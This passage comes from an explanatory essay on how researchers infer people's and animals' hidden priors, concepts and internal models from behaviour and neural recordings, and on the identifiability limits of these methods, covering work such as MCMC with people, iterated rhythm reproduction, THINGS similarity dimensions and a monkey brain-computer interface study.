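Even in these worlds, the results depend on assumptions that we can't fully check against the data. Cognitive tomography relies on the formula that links probability to response time. With the values used earlier, a response in 369 milliseconds would mean that the person gave that position a probability of 25%. If response time instead fell linearly with probability between the same two points (324 milliseconds at 62.5% and 404 at 12.5%), the same response would imply 34%. The method could still find which positions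 a person expected most, but its estimates of how strongly they expected each one would be wrong.

The chosen class of models also limits what a method can find. Wu and colleagues point out that an animal might superstitiously believe that food in one box is related to food in the other. Their method can detect this belief only if the researchers include it in the models they fit. Otherwise, the method will fit the animal's behavior as closely as possible by adjusting the rates and costs. A broader class is more likely to contain the right model, but it also tends to contain more wrong ones that fit equally well.

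Inverse rational control depends most heavily on the assumption that the animal is approximately rational. If an animal opens a box late because it is tired or distracted, the method may attribute the delay to the effort of pressing or a low expectation of food. Allowing for occasional poor choices accounts for random mistakes, but not for a consistent habit unrelated to the animal's beliefs. Nicoletti and Celani avoid this risk by assuming nothing about what the animal is trying to achieve, but the internal states they infer have no built-in meaning. Someone still has to work out whether a given state represents the belief that "there is probably food on the left" or just a tendency to go left.

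## How do psychologists recover priors and concepts?

Cognitive tomography and inverse rational control search for a model that explains what someone did in a task. Psychologists have also designed tasks in which the answers themselves reveal what a person expects. Some of these tasks recover a prior, while others recover a concept, such as what someone counts as a giraffe, or the features people use to compare objects. Each task relies on an assumption about how people answer, and researchers often can't test that assumption from the answers alone.

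### Sampling with people

Suppose an experimenter wants to know what Ruth thinks a happy face looks like. Ruth finds some faces more probable than others for a happy person, and this distribution, p(x), is her category of happy faces. She couldn't write the distribution down, but she can say which of two faces looks like the happy one.

Sanborn and Griffiths, in *Markov Chain Monte Carlo with People*, showed how to turn such choices into samples from p. A computer shows the current face x and an altered version x′, and Ruth picks the one she thinks belongs to the category. Her choice becomes the current face for the next trial. The method assumes that she picks x′ with probability

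p(x′) / (p(x) + p(x′)),

and that the computer is as likely to propose x′ when the current face is x as the other way round. Call that probability q.

If the current face already follows the distribution p, the chance that it is x and the next one is x′ equals p(x) × q × p(x′) / (p(x) + p(x′)). Swapping x and x′ leaves this expression unchanged, so moves from x to x′ are as common as moves back, and the distribution stays at p. If the chain can reach every face, it also settles into p from any starting face. The experimenter discards the early trials and treats the remaining faces as samples from Ruth's category.

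The choice rule can be justified with a Bayesian argument. Suppose one face comes from the category and the other from a source equally likely to produce either face. The formula then gives the probability that x′ is the one from the category. The method assumes that people choose each option with a probability equal to the probability they assign to its being right, which is called probability matching.

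Sanborn and Griffiths tested this with a category they had taught people. Participants learned to tell farmed fish from ocean fish by height. Ocean fish could be any height from 2.63 to 5.76 cm, while the heights of farmed fish followed a Gaussian with a mean of 3.66 or 4.72 cm and a standard deviation of 1.3 or 3.1 mm, depending on the group. Participants then repeatedly chose which of two fish came from the farm, in three interleaved chains that started from a small, a medium and a large fish. The chains usually took about 20 trials to meet, and the analysis used the next 60.

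For the 40 people in the analysis, the recovered means were close to the true ones. People trained on more variable fish produced more variable samples, but the recovered standard deviations tended to be too large. Sanborn and Griffiths excluded eight other people whose chains never crossed, so the method does not work for everyone in a short session.

The excess spread may arise because people don't match probabilities exactly. If they choose in proportion to p(x)^γ instead of p(x), the chain samples from a distribution proportional to p^γ. For a Gaussian category, this keeps the mean but divides the standard deviation by √γ, so γ = 4 would halve it and γ = 0.25 would double it. Someone who always picked the more probable fish would drive the chain to the most typical fish and keep it there, so the experimenter would learn the category's centre but not its width.

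The same uncertainty affects models A and B of Ruth. Suppose she hears about two dinners, one where Tom smiled and one where he didn't, and has to say which was on a happy day. She thinks Tom was equally likely to smile or not at the dinner that wasn't on a happy day. If she matches probabilities, she picks the dinner where he smiled 80% of the time under model A and 95% under model B. The task would then distinguish the two models, which her forecasts and phone calls could not. But with γ = 2.1, model A also gives 95%. The outsider would need to measure γ separately, perhaps by teaching Ruth a category like the farmed fish, and hope that γ is the same when she thinks about Tom.

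### Iterated learning and rhythm

In iterated learning, one person learns from examples and produces new ones, the next person learns from those, and so on. Serial reproduction is a simpler version in which each person copies what the previous person produced. The copies drift towards what people expect.

Suppose each learner has a prior p(h) over hypotheses, sees data d, draws a hypothesis from the posterior p(h | d), and produces new data from that hypothesis. If the hypotheses at one step follow the prior, the data they produce follow p(d), the distribution the learners expect. The next learner's hypotheses then have the distribution

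Σ p(h′ | d) p(d) = p(h′), summing over d,

which is the prior again. *Quantifying Human Priors over Social and Navigation Networks* (2024) gives the conditions for the chain to converge. It must be possible to get from any hypothesis to any other in a finite number of steps, and the chain must not cycle with a fixed period. The rule for moving from one hypothesis to the next must also stay the same, so the learners have to share a prior, or one person has to supply every step.

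In *Integer Ratio Priors on Musical Rhythm Revealed Cross-culturally by Iterated Reproduction*, Jacoby and McDermott (2017) had each listener tap along to a rhythm, then used the tapped version as the next rhythm for that listener to copy, and so on. In the three-click version that PsyPost describes, the pattern repeats every two seconds, and the intervals between clicks are random at first. For example, intervals of 560, 470 and 970 milliseconds might drift towards 500, 500 and 1,000, a 1:1:2 ratio.

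The 2017 study compared listeners from the United States with the Tsimane', an Indigenous society in Bolivia. In *Commonality and variation in mental representations of music*, Jacoby, Polak and colleagues (2024) extended the comparison to 39 groups in 15 countries. They concluded that people commonly divide rhythms into categories centred on small whole-number ratios. The importance of particular ratios differed between groups, often in line with local music. In an MIT article republished by Medical Xpress (2024), McDermott says that students and people recruited online look much more alike across countries, so testing only them would have missed much of this variation.

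Recovering a prior from the chain depends on people sampling from their posterior. Suppose a listener recognises only two rhythms, an even one (1:1:1) and a long-ended one (1:1:2), and expects them 60% and 40% of the time. In 10% of reproductions, a slip turns one into the other. A listener who samples will sometimes hear a long-ended rhythm as a badly played even one, just often enough that 60% of the rhythms in the chain end up even.

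The chain can fail to recover the prior if the listener always chooses the more probable interpretation. An even-sounding rhythm is 93% likely to be even, and a long-ended one is 86% likely to be long-ended, so this listener interprets every rhythm as it sounds. Only slips change the rhythm, and they are equally common in both directions. The chain therefore spends half its time on each rhythm, as it would for any prior between 10% and 90%. If the listener instead expected even rhythms 95% of the time, they would interpret everything as even, and the chain would never leave that rhythm, even though the prior gives the long-ended one a 5% chance.

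The rhythm studies are therefore better evidence about which rhythms listeners treat as categories than about how strongly they expect each one. Groups could also differ in their results because they confuse different rhythms, but the results match local music, so different expectations are the more likely explanation.

How close the result gets to the prior also depends on the number of repetitions. For the sampling listener with 10% slips, each repetition removes 37% of the remaining distance to the prior, so ten repetitions remove 99% of it. With 1% slips, ten repetitions would remove only about a third, and the result would still depend heavily on the starting rhythms.

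### Which object is the odd one out?

Priors and categories describe how probable someone finds things. Psychologists also study which features people use to compare them. In *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations*, Hebart, Contier and colleagues (2023) collected 4.70 million judgments from 12,340 people about photographs of 1,854 objects from the THINGS collection. In each trial, a participant saw three objects and picked the one least like the other two. The judgments cover fewer than one in 200 of the 1.06 billion possible sets of three.

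The model behind the analysis comes from Zheng, Baker and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior*. It gives each object a score of zero or more on every dimension. The similarity of two objects is the sum, over all dimensions, of the products of their scores:

S(i, j) = xᵢ₁xⱼ₁ + xᵢ₂xⱼ₂ + …

The probability that people group a pair together, leaving the third object out, is proportional to e^S, where S is the pair's similarity. In a made-up example with two dimensions, food and redness, a tomato scores 1.5 and 1, milk scores 1.5 and 0, and a fire engine scores 0 and 1. The similarities are 2.25 for tomato and milk, 1 for tomato and fire engine, and 0 for milk and fire engine. The model predicts that 72% of people pick the fire engine as the odd one out, 21% the milk and 8% the tomato.

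An algorithm adjusts the scores to make the observed choices probable, subject to a penalty proportional to the sum of all the scores. This penalty favours sparse solutions, in which most scores are zero. Zheng and colleagues started with 90 dimensions and 1.45 million judgments. The penalty shrank many dimensions almost to nothing, and they kept the remaining 49. With the larger data set, Hebart and colleagues obtained 66. Most of the dimensions are easy to name, such as "animal-related" or "colorful". Some of the new dimensions are parts of old ones. For example, a mixture of plants and greenness split into two dimensions. The amount of data therefore affects how finely the method divides people's concepts, although Hebart and colleagues expected the number of dimensions to level off at about 67.

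Without further constraints, this model would have the rotation problem of factor analysis, because rotating the axes leaves every similarity unchanged. After a 45-degree rotation, the tomato would score 1.77 and −0.35, milk 1.06 and −1.06, and the fire engine 0.71 and 0.71. These scores predict the same choices but no longer separate food from redness. The model excludes them because it doesn't allow negative scores. In this example, that constraint is enough to fix the axes, except for their order. Milk is purely food and the fire engine is purely red, so any other rotation would make one of their scores negative.

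If every object has some of both features, the ban still allows small rotations, and the penalty determines which one the algorithm selects. Suppose one object scores 0.94 and 0.34, and another scores 0.34 and 0.94. Turning the axes by 20 degrees changes the first object's scores to 1 and 0 and the second's to 0.64 and 0.77. The total falls from 2.56 to 2.41, so the algorithm selects the turned axes even if people use the original ones. Turning the axes 20 degrees the other way gives the same total, so the choice between the two solutions is arbitrary.

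Simulations in *Similarity-based representation factorization for revealing interpretable dimensions in representational data* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026) show the same weakness. The method also requires non-negative scores, but it works from a table of similarities and chooses the number of dimensions by how well they predict similarities left out of the fit. It recovered the true dimensions accurately when each object belonged to only a few of them, and less accurately when the dimensions were diffuse and overlapping. Such sparsity seems reasonable for photographs of objects, since most objects have nothing to do with food, for example, but it is less obviously right for the features of a friend's state of mind.

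Repeating the fit is only a partial check, because the algorithm could find the same dimensions every time even if people don't use them. Zheng and colleagues ran theirs 11 more times from different random starting points. On average, about 39 of the 49 dimensions matched closely between any two runs. Muttenthaler, McClure and colleagues (2022), in *VICE*, developed a version that gives more consistent results, and Hebart and colleagues chose the most reliable of 72 runs.

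*Revealing Key Dimensions Underlying the Recognition of Dynamic Human Actions* (2025) addresses that question more directly. The researchers obtained 28 dimensions for videos of actions, then asked 21 new people to rate 20 videos on each dimension, given only example videos to show what it meant. Similarities calculated from these ratings correlated at 0.78 with those from the model, so people can evidently understand and apply the dimensions. But rotating the dimensions would leave the similarities largely unchanged, so the test is weaker evidence that people use these particular dimensions to judge which actions are alike.

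The THINGS dimensions also describe a pooled population rather than any one person. The 66-dimension model predicts about 64% of choices, compared with 33% for guessing. Because people disagree with one another, no model that ignores who is answering could do much better than 68%. That ceiling rose to 86% when the same person saw the same three objects again. The 86% figure is probably too high, since the repeat came only 16 to 20 trials later, but the gap between the two ceilings still allows for considerable differences between individuals' concepts.

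### Prior, noise and the cost of error

Many experiments on perception ask people to estimate something the experimenter can measure, such as the length of a time interval. The usual model has three hidden components, which are the person's prior, the noise in their senses, and a loss function that represents how bad they consider each error. In this model, the person combines the prior with a noisy measurement and gives the answer with the lowest expected loss.

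Acerbi, Ma and Vijayakumar (2014) point out in *A Framework for Testing Identifiability of Bayesian Models of Perception* that this answer depends only on the product of the three. Someone who thought a certain interval twice as likely but cared half as much about errors on it would give the same answers. Ruth's bets on Tom's mood had the same problem.

Researchers usually limit this ambiguity by assuming a simple form for each component. Even then, a change in one component can offset a change in another. In this made-up example, two people hear an interval and reproduce it by pressing a key. Both expect intervals of about 700 milliseconds, and all the distributions are Gaussian.

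| | Person 1 | Person 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the prior | 100 ms | 200 ms |
| Standard deviation of sensory noise | 50 ms | 100 ms |
| Weight on the measurement | 80% | 80% |
| Average response to 800 ms | 780 ms | 780 ms |
| Spread of responses due to sensory noise | 40 ms | 80 ms |
| Spread due to noise in pressing the key | 75 ms | 29 ms |
| Total spread of responses | 85 ms | 85 ms |

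The weight is the prior's variance divided by the sum of the prior's variance and the noise variance, so doubling both standard deviations leaves it unchanged. Person 2's senses are noisier, but their hand is steadier by enough to keep the total variability of their responses the same. The two people's responses therefore have the same distribution for every interval, even though person 2's prior is much wider.

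Acerbi and colleagues found this trade-off between sensory and motor noise in a simulated timing experiment, where it distorted the recovered prior. Running only one of the two conditions, with twice as many trials, helped only slightly. Measuring motor noise in a separate experiment removed most of the problem. In *Inverse decision-making using neural amortized Bayesian actors*, Straub, Niehues and colleagues (2024) likewise could not reliably separate the width of the prior from sensory noise until they fixed one of them, so in their tests they held sensory noise at its true value, as if it had been measured beforehand.

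Acerbi and colleagues had more success when they simulated speed perception, in which people expect slow movement. They recovered the prior fairly accurately, even when the simulated people could be wrong about how noisy their own senses were. This experiment included high-contrast and low-contrast images, which gave two levels of sensory noise.

Hahn, Wang and Wei (2026), in *Identifiability of Bayesian models of perception*, have since proved that varying the noise is often enough to separate all three components. They consider loss functions in which the cost is the size of the error raised to some power p, and they assume that sensory noise is small. Their results depend on what the experimenter knows and varies:

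- **The precision of the senses** is identifiable from one noise level, even if the loss function is unknown. The less the responses to two nearby stimuli overlap, the more precisely the person senses the difference.
- **The prior** is also identifiable from one noise level if the loss function is known. With squared error (p = 2), the average error at a stimulus is (1/J)(log prior)′ + (1/J)′, where J is the precision at that stimulus and ′ means the rate of change. Since the responses reveal both J and the average error, the experimenter can solve for the prior.
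- **The prior and the loss function together** are usually not identifiable from one noise level, but usually are from two or more.

*The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function* (2025) studies how people perceive probabilities, using the same kind of assumption as the second result. It infers both the prior and the sensory encoding from behavior, but assumes a squared-error loss.

A wrong assumption about the loss function can distort the recovered prior. If the true power is p₁ and the experimenter assumes p₂, the recovered prior is the true one multiplied by J^((p₂ − p₁)/4). For example, suppose someone senses vertical lines with four times the precision of diagonal ones, expects both equally often, and minimises squared error. An experimenter who assumed p = 4 would conclude that this person expects vertical lines twice as often. The wrong model would fit the data just as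 well as the right one, because the prior and the loss function both shift the estimates and the experimenter sees only the combined shift. Changing the noise usually distinguishes the two models, because how the shift grows with noise depends on the loss function.

Hahn and colleagues checked this on published data from people who judged the orientation of patterns shown for between 20 milliseconds and one second. They used Hahn and Wei's 2024 procedure, which fits the prior, the sensory encoding and the noise together for each candidate loss function. The candidates fitted almost equally well with 2,000 trials at a single exposure time, but were much easier to tell apart when the same number of trials was spread over two very different exposure times. A high power, such as p = 8, fitted the full data better than the squared error that earlier studies had often assumed.

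The recovered prior in that experiment was close to uniform, like the orientations people saw during the task. People's sensory precision instead matched how often each orientation occurs in ordinary scenes. A prior recovered this way may therefore describe what someone has learned to expect in the laboratory rather than what they expect outside it.

Some models remain ambiguous however many noise levels the experimenter uses. Hahn and colleagues proved that these are vanishingly rare among all possible models, but one of them is a standard model of how people judge time. It assumes that the smallest noticeable difference grows in proportion to the interval and that the prior is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. Hahn and Wei found in 2024 that this prior fitted timing data better than the alternatives they tried. In simulations, teaching people to expect a different pattern of intervals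 made the loss function identifiable again, but nobody has yet tried this with real participants to identify the loss function.

The proofs also cover only a single continuous quantity that the experimenter can set, such as an angle or a duration. Hahn and colleagues say the proofs don't apply to models with discrete or high-dimensional latent variables. Ruth's model of Tom has both, and an experimenter can't show her a known amount of his happiness and measure how far off her estimate is.

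## What do brain recordings add to behavior?

An experimenter who sees only someone's answers has to work out how much of each error comes from mistaken expectations and how much from noisy senses or an unsteady hand. Brain recordings might help, because two people who give the same response can have different brain activity beforehand. The clearest demonstration comes from monkeys that moved a cursor with their motor cortex.

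### A cursor controlled by neurons

*Internal models for interpreting neural population activity during sensorimotor control* (Golub, Yu and Chase, 2015) studied two rhesus monkeys with electrodes in the primary motor cortex, an area that normally helps control the limbs. The monkeys sat with their arms restrained while a brain-machine interface turned the activity of the recorded neurons into cursor movements. On each trial, one of 16 targets appeared on a circle around the cursor, and the monkey earned water by moving the cursor there and holding it still. Both monkeys reached nearly every target, on average in less than a second.

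The cursor followed a rule that the experimenters had set:

xₜ = Axₜ₋₁ + Buₜ + b

Here xₜ is the cursor's position and velocity at time step t, and uₜ is the recorded neural activity. Each step lasts 33 milliseconds. The matrix B sets the direction in which each neuron's activity pushes the cursor, b corrects for the neurons' normal firing, and A carries the cursor's position over from one step to the next.

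Even a skilled monkey sometimes sent the cursor off course. Golub and colleagues suspected that this happened because the monkeys were wrong about how their neurons moved the cursor, rather than because of random noise in the brain, which would be the usual explanation. They looked for a second rule of the same form, with its own Ã, B̃ and b̃, under which the monkey's activity would have been sensible.

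The monkey's own predictions matter here because it sees the cursor late. New visual information took at least 100 milliseconds to affect the recorded activity. Even so, the monkeys' commands pointed more accurately at the target from the cursor's current position than from the position they had last seen, which suggests that they were predicting where the cursor had got to. The method makes three assumptions about each step:

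1. The monkey starts from the last position and velocity it has seen.
2. It applies its own rule to the commands it has sent since then, and so predicts where the cursor is now.
3. It produces activity that, under its own rule, would move the cursor straight from there to the target.

An algorithm searches for the Ã, B̃ and b̃ that best fit the recorded activity. Golub and colleagues then applied the estimated rule to trials they had left out of the fit, without giving the model the target's position. If the rule had captured only noise, the movements it implied on these trials would not be expected to point at the target.

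They usually pointed almost straight at it, even when the real cursor was off course. The mismatch between the monkeys' rule and the real one explained roughly 65% of the cursor's errors in direction (70% for one monkey and 59% for the other).

### Many patterns, one movement

The cursor's path alone could not have shown this, because many patterns of neural activity produce the same movement. In a made-up example with three neurons, the real rule is that each spike from neuron 1 pushes the cursor one unit to the right, each spike from neuron 3 pushes it one unit to the left, and neuron 2 does nothing. The monkey wrongly assumes that neuron 2 has the effect that neuron 3 really has.

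| Spikes from neurons 1, 2 and 3 | Actual movement | Movement the monkey expects |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 3 | 2 right | none |
| 5, 5, 7 | 2 left | none |
| 4, 4, 4 | none | none |
| 7, 5, 5 | 2 right | 2 right |

In the first three rows, the monkey is trying to move the cursor straight ahead, but the cursor drifts right in the first, left in the second, and not at all in the third. Someone who watched only the cursor would probably attribute the drift to noise. Recording the neurons would reveal that neurons 1 and 2 always fire equally when the target is straight ahead. The first and last rows give the same movement, but the monkey intended it only in the last.

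In the real monkeys, the electrodes picked up an average of 26 units in one and 39 in the other. A unit is a neuron, or a few neurons that the equipment couldn't separate. A velocity on a flat screen is two numbers, so the activity of 26 units can vary in 24 independent ways without affecting it.

Golub and colleagues tested whether this extra information mattered. When they fitted their method to the cursor's velocity instead of the neural activity, the estimated rule no longer explained the errors. They also shuffled the part of the activity that had no effect on the cursor, which left every movement unchanged, and again the rule did not explain the errors.

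The monkeys could produce movements in practically any direction, so the errors didn't come from an inability to produce the right activity. Golub and colleagues also simulated monkeys that knew the real rule but had realistic noise in their neurons. The simulated activity fitted the real rule better than the estimated one, the opposite of what they had found in the real monkeys.

Two further results support the estimated rule, because the fitting procedure does not guarantee them. In 36 sessions with one monkey, the experimenters changed the direction in which some units pushed the cursor. The estimated rule gradually shifted towards the new rule, then back after they restored the original. The estimated rule also implied that both monkeys meant to hold the cursor steadier before a movement, and to move it faster afterwards, than the interface allowed. This fits a known difficulty in controlling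 speed with such interfaces, although the method assumes nothing about speed.

### What the interface made possible

The experiment worked because the experimenters set up an unusually simple world. They knew where the monkey was trying to go. They had written the real rule and made it linear, so they could compare it directly with the monkey's version. They also recorded every signal that moved the cursor. In an ordinary reach, the arm's physics are complicated, the brain gets feedback from the muscles as well as the eyes, and electrodes pick up only a small share of the neurons involved.

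Golub and colleagues could infer the monkeys' beliefs because they knew the monkeys' goal, as with the doctor who was known to want cures. The recordings described the monkeys' actions in much more detail, with dozens of numbers at each step instead of two. They did not directly measure the beliefs, which other brain areas, such as the cerebellum, may compute.

The experimenters proposed the variables (the cursor's position and velocity) and the form of the rule in advance. They discovered how each monkey thought its neurons affected these variables, but learned less about how it kept track of the cursor. Versions of the model in which the monkey used its earlier commands to predict the cursor's position did about as well as versions without this prediction. Most of the explained error came from the direction in which the monkey meant to move, and this direction depended little on exactly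 where it thought the cursor was.

### Looking for beliefs in neural activity

Researchers can't directly observe a foraging animal's belief about where food is, but they can estimate it from the animal's behavior using inverse rational control. In *Rational thoughts in neural codes*, Wu, Kwon and colleagues (2020) combined this method with an analysis of neural activity. Both the behavior and the neural activity in their test came from simulated agents.

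The researchers start with the beliefs that inverse rational control attributes to the agent at each moment, and look for patterns of activity that represent them. They then test whether these patterns change over time as the beliefs should, and examine how they lead to actions. In Baylor College of Medicine's *AI helps scientists understand brain activity behind thoughts*, the neuroscientist Xaq Pitkow explains that researchers can be more confident in the result if the modeled thoughts and their neural representations change in parallel. The researchers proposed the belief in advance and used the analysis to discover how the network represented and updated it. The method recovered the simulated agents' internal model, their rewards and the way their beliefs changed.

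Such a test might distinguish the two foragers that behaved identically, both pressing the button two steps after emptying a box. Forager 1's belief that there was food rose from 0 to 20% and then to 34%, while forager 2's rose from 0 to 15% and then to 27%. Suppose some of their neurons fire in proportion to this belief, on a scale the experimenter doesn't know. Whatever the scale, forager 1's second increase in firing would be 14/20, or 70%, of its first, and forager 2's would be 12/15, or 80%, so the experimenter could use these ratios to tell the animals apart.

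But this works only if the firing is proportional to the belief. If the firing of forager 2's neurons followed its belief raised to the power 0.9, which is very nearly a straight line, the second increase in its firing would also be about 70% of the first, and the experimenter would mistake forager 2 for forager 1. Cognitive tomography's formula for response times has a similar weakness.

Finding a variable in the brain also doesn't show that the animal is using it. In one foraging task, mice switched between strategies that depended on different quantities. Their secondary motor cortex represented the quantities for several strategies at once, regardless of which strategy best explained the mouse's behavior at the time.

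A different approach uses the fluctuations in neural activity that remain when the stimulus stays the same. Lange and Haefner (2022), in *Task-induced neural covariability as a signature of approximate Bayesian learning and inference*, assume that sensory neurons represent what the brain infers about a stimulus, which depends on expectations as well as on the senses. Suppose someone has to judge whether a set of stripes tilts clockwise or anticlockwise. Whenever they happen to expect a clockwise tilt, the activity of their sensory neurons should shift slightly, as it would for a real clockwise tilt. Over many trials with identical stripes, activity should therefore rise and fall together in the neurons that respond more strongly to clockwise tilts. If the person misunderstood the task and was looking for something else, activity should rise and fall together in a different set of neurons.

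This idea is attractive because the experimenter does not need to know what the person believes at each moment. Lange and Haefner found some support for their predictions in earlier recordings, but they showed only in simulation that the fluctuations can reveal what a subject believes about a task.

### Places that look the same

Recordings from animals have revealed distinctions that would be hard to see in their behavior. Sun, Winnubst and colleagues (2025), in *Learning produces an orthogonalized state machine in the hippocampus*, trained 11 mice to run along a corridor in virtual reality and lick for water. The water was available in a zone near the start on some runs and in a zone farther along on others. A pattern on the walls showed which kind of run it was, but the mice passed it before they reached either zone. The two corridors otherwise looked identical, and each had four stretches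 with the same grey walls. To know where it was in a grey stretch, a mouse therefore had to keep track of which corridor it was in and how far along it had run.

Sun and colleagues recorded from the mouse hippocampus, a brain area important for memory and navigation. They imaged about 4,700 neurons per mouse in a typical session and followed about 4,000 of them across weeks of training. To compare two places, they correlated the activity of all the neurons when the mouse was in one place with their activity when it was in the other.

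In the first session, the grey stretches produced moderately similar activity in most mice, but by the third the activity was much more distinct. Activity in the two corridors also became distinct, usually first just before the far zone and later just before the near one. This order makes sense because a mouse approaching the far zone has already either had its water or not, while before the near zone it has only its memory of the wall pattern to go on. In most mice, activity at the very start and end of the corridors stayed similar. Sun and colleagues point out that once a mouse has collected its water, it has no information about the next run until it sees the next wall pattern.

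The finished pattern resembles a state machine, a set of separate states with rules for moving between them. Sun and colleagues compared it with several artificial models that had learned the same task. Some also ended up with separate states, but only one, a type of hidden Markov model, went through the same stages of learning as the mice.

The experimenters built the hidden states into the task, so they knew in advance which distinctions a mouse might make. They learned from the brain recordings which of these the mice made, and in what order. Licking is much less informative, because a trained mouse has no reason to lick in most of the grey stretches, whether or not it can tell them apart.

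A recording could in principle reveal the same kind of thing about Ruth. If she divided Tom's unhappy days into sad and lonely ones but acted the same way on both, her behavior would not show the division. Two distinct patterns of brain activity would suggest it but would not prove it, because her brain might be responding to some difference between the days that is unrelated to Tom's mood.

### Landmarks the monkeys couldn't see

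In *Mental navigation in the primate entorhinal cortex*, Neupane, Fiete and Jazayeri (2024) had two monkeys navigate without any visual feedback as they moved. The monkeys first learned the order of six pictures, equally spaced along a line. On each trial, a monkey saw a starting picture and a target picture, then pushed a joystick left or right to move along the line and let go when it thought it had arrived. The line moved at a constant speed of one picture every 0.65 seconds, so to travel three pictures to the right, the monkey had to hold the joystick to the right for 1.95 seconds.

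Neupane and colleagues trained the monkeys on 15 of the 30 combinations of start and target, then tested them on the other 15. The monkeys did well on the new combinations from the first session, which is good behavioral evidence that they had learned how the pictures were arranged rather than memorised an answer for each pair. However, it doesn't show what the monkeys did during the movement. A monkey might work out that it needed 1.95 seconds and then time that interval, or it might imagine passing each picture.

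The recordings favour the second account. In the entorhinal cortex, an area closely connected to the hippocampus, many neurons briefly became more active at regular intervals during the movement. Neupane and colleagues reasoned that if these bursts marked the unseen pictures, they should be 0.65 seconds apart. About 37% of the neurons they analysed in one monkey and 36% in the other had a significant rhythm, generally at or near that interval. The monkeys' eyes and hands showed no such rhythm. The neural rhythm was weaker when the monkey made a mistake, and slightly slower when the monkey went too far.

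The researchers had proposed in advance that this area would help the monkeys navigate without sensory input. They discovered the bursts later, then tested this finding by predicting when the bursts would occur. Just before the monkey let go of the joystick, the activity also depended more on the distance travelled than on the starting or target picture. So the recordings are better evidence that the monkeys represented their progress along the line than that they pictured a particular image at each point.

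The neural results also led to a new prediction about behavior. Neupane and colleagues built a model of the network in which each imagined landmark partly resets the monkey's estimate of its position, which reduces the accumulated error. As a rough illustration, suppose a monkey's timing is typically off by 10% of the interval. If it timed 1.95 seconds in one go, it would be off by about 0.20 seconds. If it timed three separate intervals of 0.65 seconds, the errors would partly cancel and it would be off by about 0.11 seconds in total. Neupane and colleagues went back to the data and found the predicted reduction in variability in both the neural activity and the behavior.

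### Recordings from people

These animals spent a long time learning small, artificial tasks, and findings from such tasks may not apply elsewhere. Pitkow and Angelaki (2017), in *How the Brain Might Work*, warn that if a task involves only a few variables, the average neural activity can't reveal more than a few. Brain activity may therefore look simple only because the task is simple. They recommend recording large numbers of neurons during more natural behavior, but in a more natural task, the experimenter is less likely to know the true rules or what the animal wants.

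Video games are a compromise, because they are varied but have rules the researcher knows. In *The neural architecture of theory-based reinforcement learning*, Tomov, Tsividis and colleagues (2023) scanned people as they learned to play Atari-style games. They used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity. They hypothesized that players learn an intuitive theory of each game and use it to plan. Such a theory might include the idea that touching a certain kind of object ends the game.

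Tomov and colleagues found evidence that the prefrontal cortex represents these theories. When the theory changed, they found signs of updating there and in visual areas at the back of the brain, and the representation of the theory briefly strengthened. They had proposed the theories in advance, using a computational model, and found where and when brain activity matched them. This supports the idea that people use something like a theory when they play, but it is weaker evidence about what any one player's theory contained, because the contents came from the model and not from the scans.

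Brain data can also help choose between two explanations of the same behavior. In *Interacting with volatile environments stabilizes hidden-state inference and its brain signatures*, people tracked a hidden state that occasionally reversed. They changed their minds more slowly in one version of the task. This could be because they expected fewer reversals, or because of confirmation bias, in which people filter out evidence against what they already believe. The researchers used magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the magnetic fields that brain activity produces outside the head. They could work out the strength of the contrary evidence from these signals equally well in both versions, so the participants' brains had apparently not filtered it out. People might still have given it less weight when they decided, but this is unlikely because their choices were equally sensitive to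 the evidence in both versions.

Other studies estimate someone's belief from behavior and look for brain activity that follows it. In *Active disambiguation guides inferring controllability and cause in social interactions*, people had to learn how much control they had over an outcome. Activity in the supramarginal gyrus, a region on the side of the brain, followed their estimated belief about this (p = 0.026) and followed changes in that belief more clearly (p < 0.001). The researchers had proposed the variable in advance, and found that this region carried information about it. The evidence that activity followed the belief itself is modest, since chance alone would produce a result at least that strong about once in 38 attempts.

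All these human methods give a much coarser picture than the monkeys' electrodes did. The blood-oxygen signal in fMRI lags several seconds behind neural activity, and each point in a typical scan combines the activity of hundreds of thousands of neurons. MEG can follow changes from one millisecond to the next, but its sensors are outside the skull and also pick up the combined activity of very large groups of neurons. In the three-neuron example, a scanner that measured only the total activity of neurons 2 and 3 could not show that the monkey was balancing neuron 1 against neuron 2. Surgeons sometimes place electrodes inside a person's brain, for instance to find the source of epileptic seizures. But the patient's medical needs determine where the electrodes go, and the electrodes cover only a small part of the brain.

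Better equipment would not remove every ambiguity about Ruth. Suppose a researcher looked for brain activity that followed her belief about Tom's happiness. Under model A, she is 82% sure that he is happy after a smile and 44% sure otherwise. Under model B, the figures are 56% and 6%. Each belief takes only two values, and the lower one is always for dinners without a smile, so any activity that rises and falls with one belief does so with the other. The foragers' beliefs took three values, which is why their ratios could differ. To separate the two models of Ruth in this way, the researcher would need to give her more varied evidence about Tom and know how her neurons turn a belief into activity.

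## Does a good fit to brain data show the right model?

In most of the brain studies so far, researchers proposed a model and then found activity that matched it. A match is weaker evidence for a model the more other models would have matched too. Psychologists argued about a version of this problem in the 1970s, while debating what people store in their heads when they imagine something.

### Pictures or statements

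Someone who imagines a chessboard might store something like a picture, or a set of abstract statements about which piece is where. Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, argued that behavior cannot show which. An experiment always tests a representation together with the processes that use it, so two theories with different representations can predict the same behavior if their processes compensate for the difference.

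His proof uses three processes. Encoding, E, turns a stimulus into an internal representation. Transformation, T, turns one representation into another, and decoding, D, turns a representation into a response. Now take a rival theory with different representations, and suppose that a function f translates each of the original representations into one of the rival's, while f⁻¹ translates back. The rival can use these processes, applied from right to left:

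E\* = f·E, T\* = f·T·f⁻¹, D\* = D·f⁻¹

Each f⁻¹ undoes the f before it, so every stimulus leads to the same response as in the original theory.

Ruth could store her belief about Tom in either of two formats related in this way. Under model A, the odds that he is happy are 0.7/0.3, or 2.33. A smile is twice as likely on a happy day, so seeing one doubles the odds to 4.67, or the 82% probability calculated earlier. Her brain could store the odds and multiply them by 2, or store their natural logarithm and add log 2, which takes the logarithm from 0.85 to 1.54. Here f is the logarithm, and Ruth phones Tom on the same days either way. Models A and B are related in the same way, since every belief in model A has a counterpart in model B, and the lower threshold for phoning is the compensating change in D.

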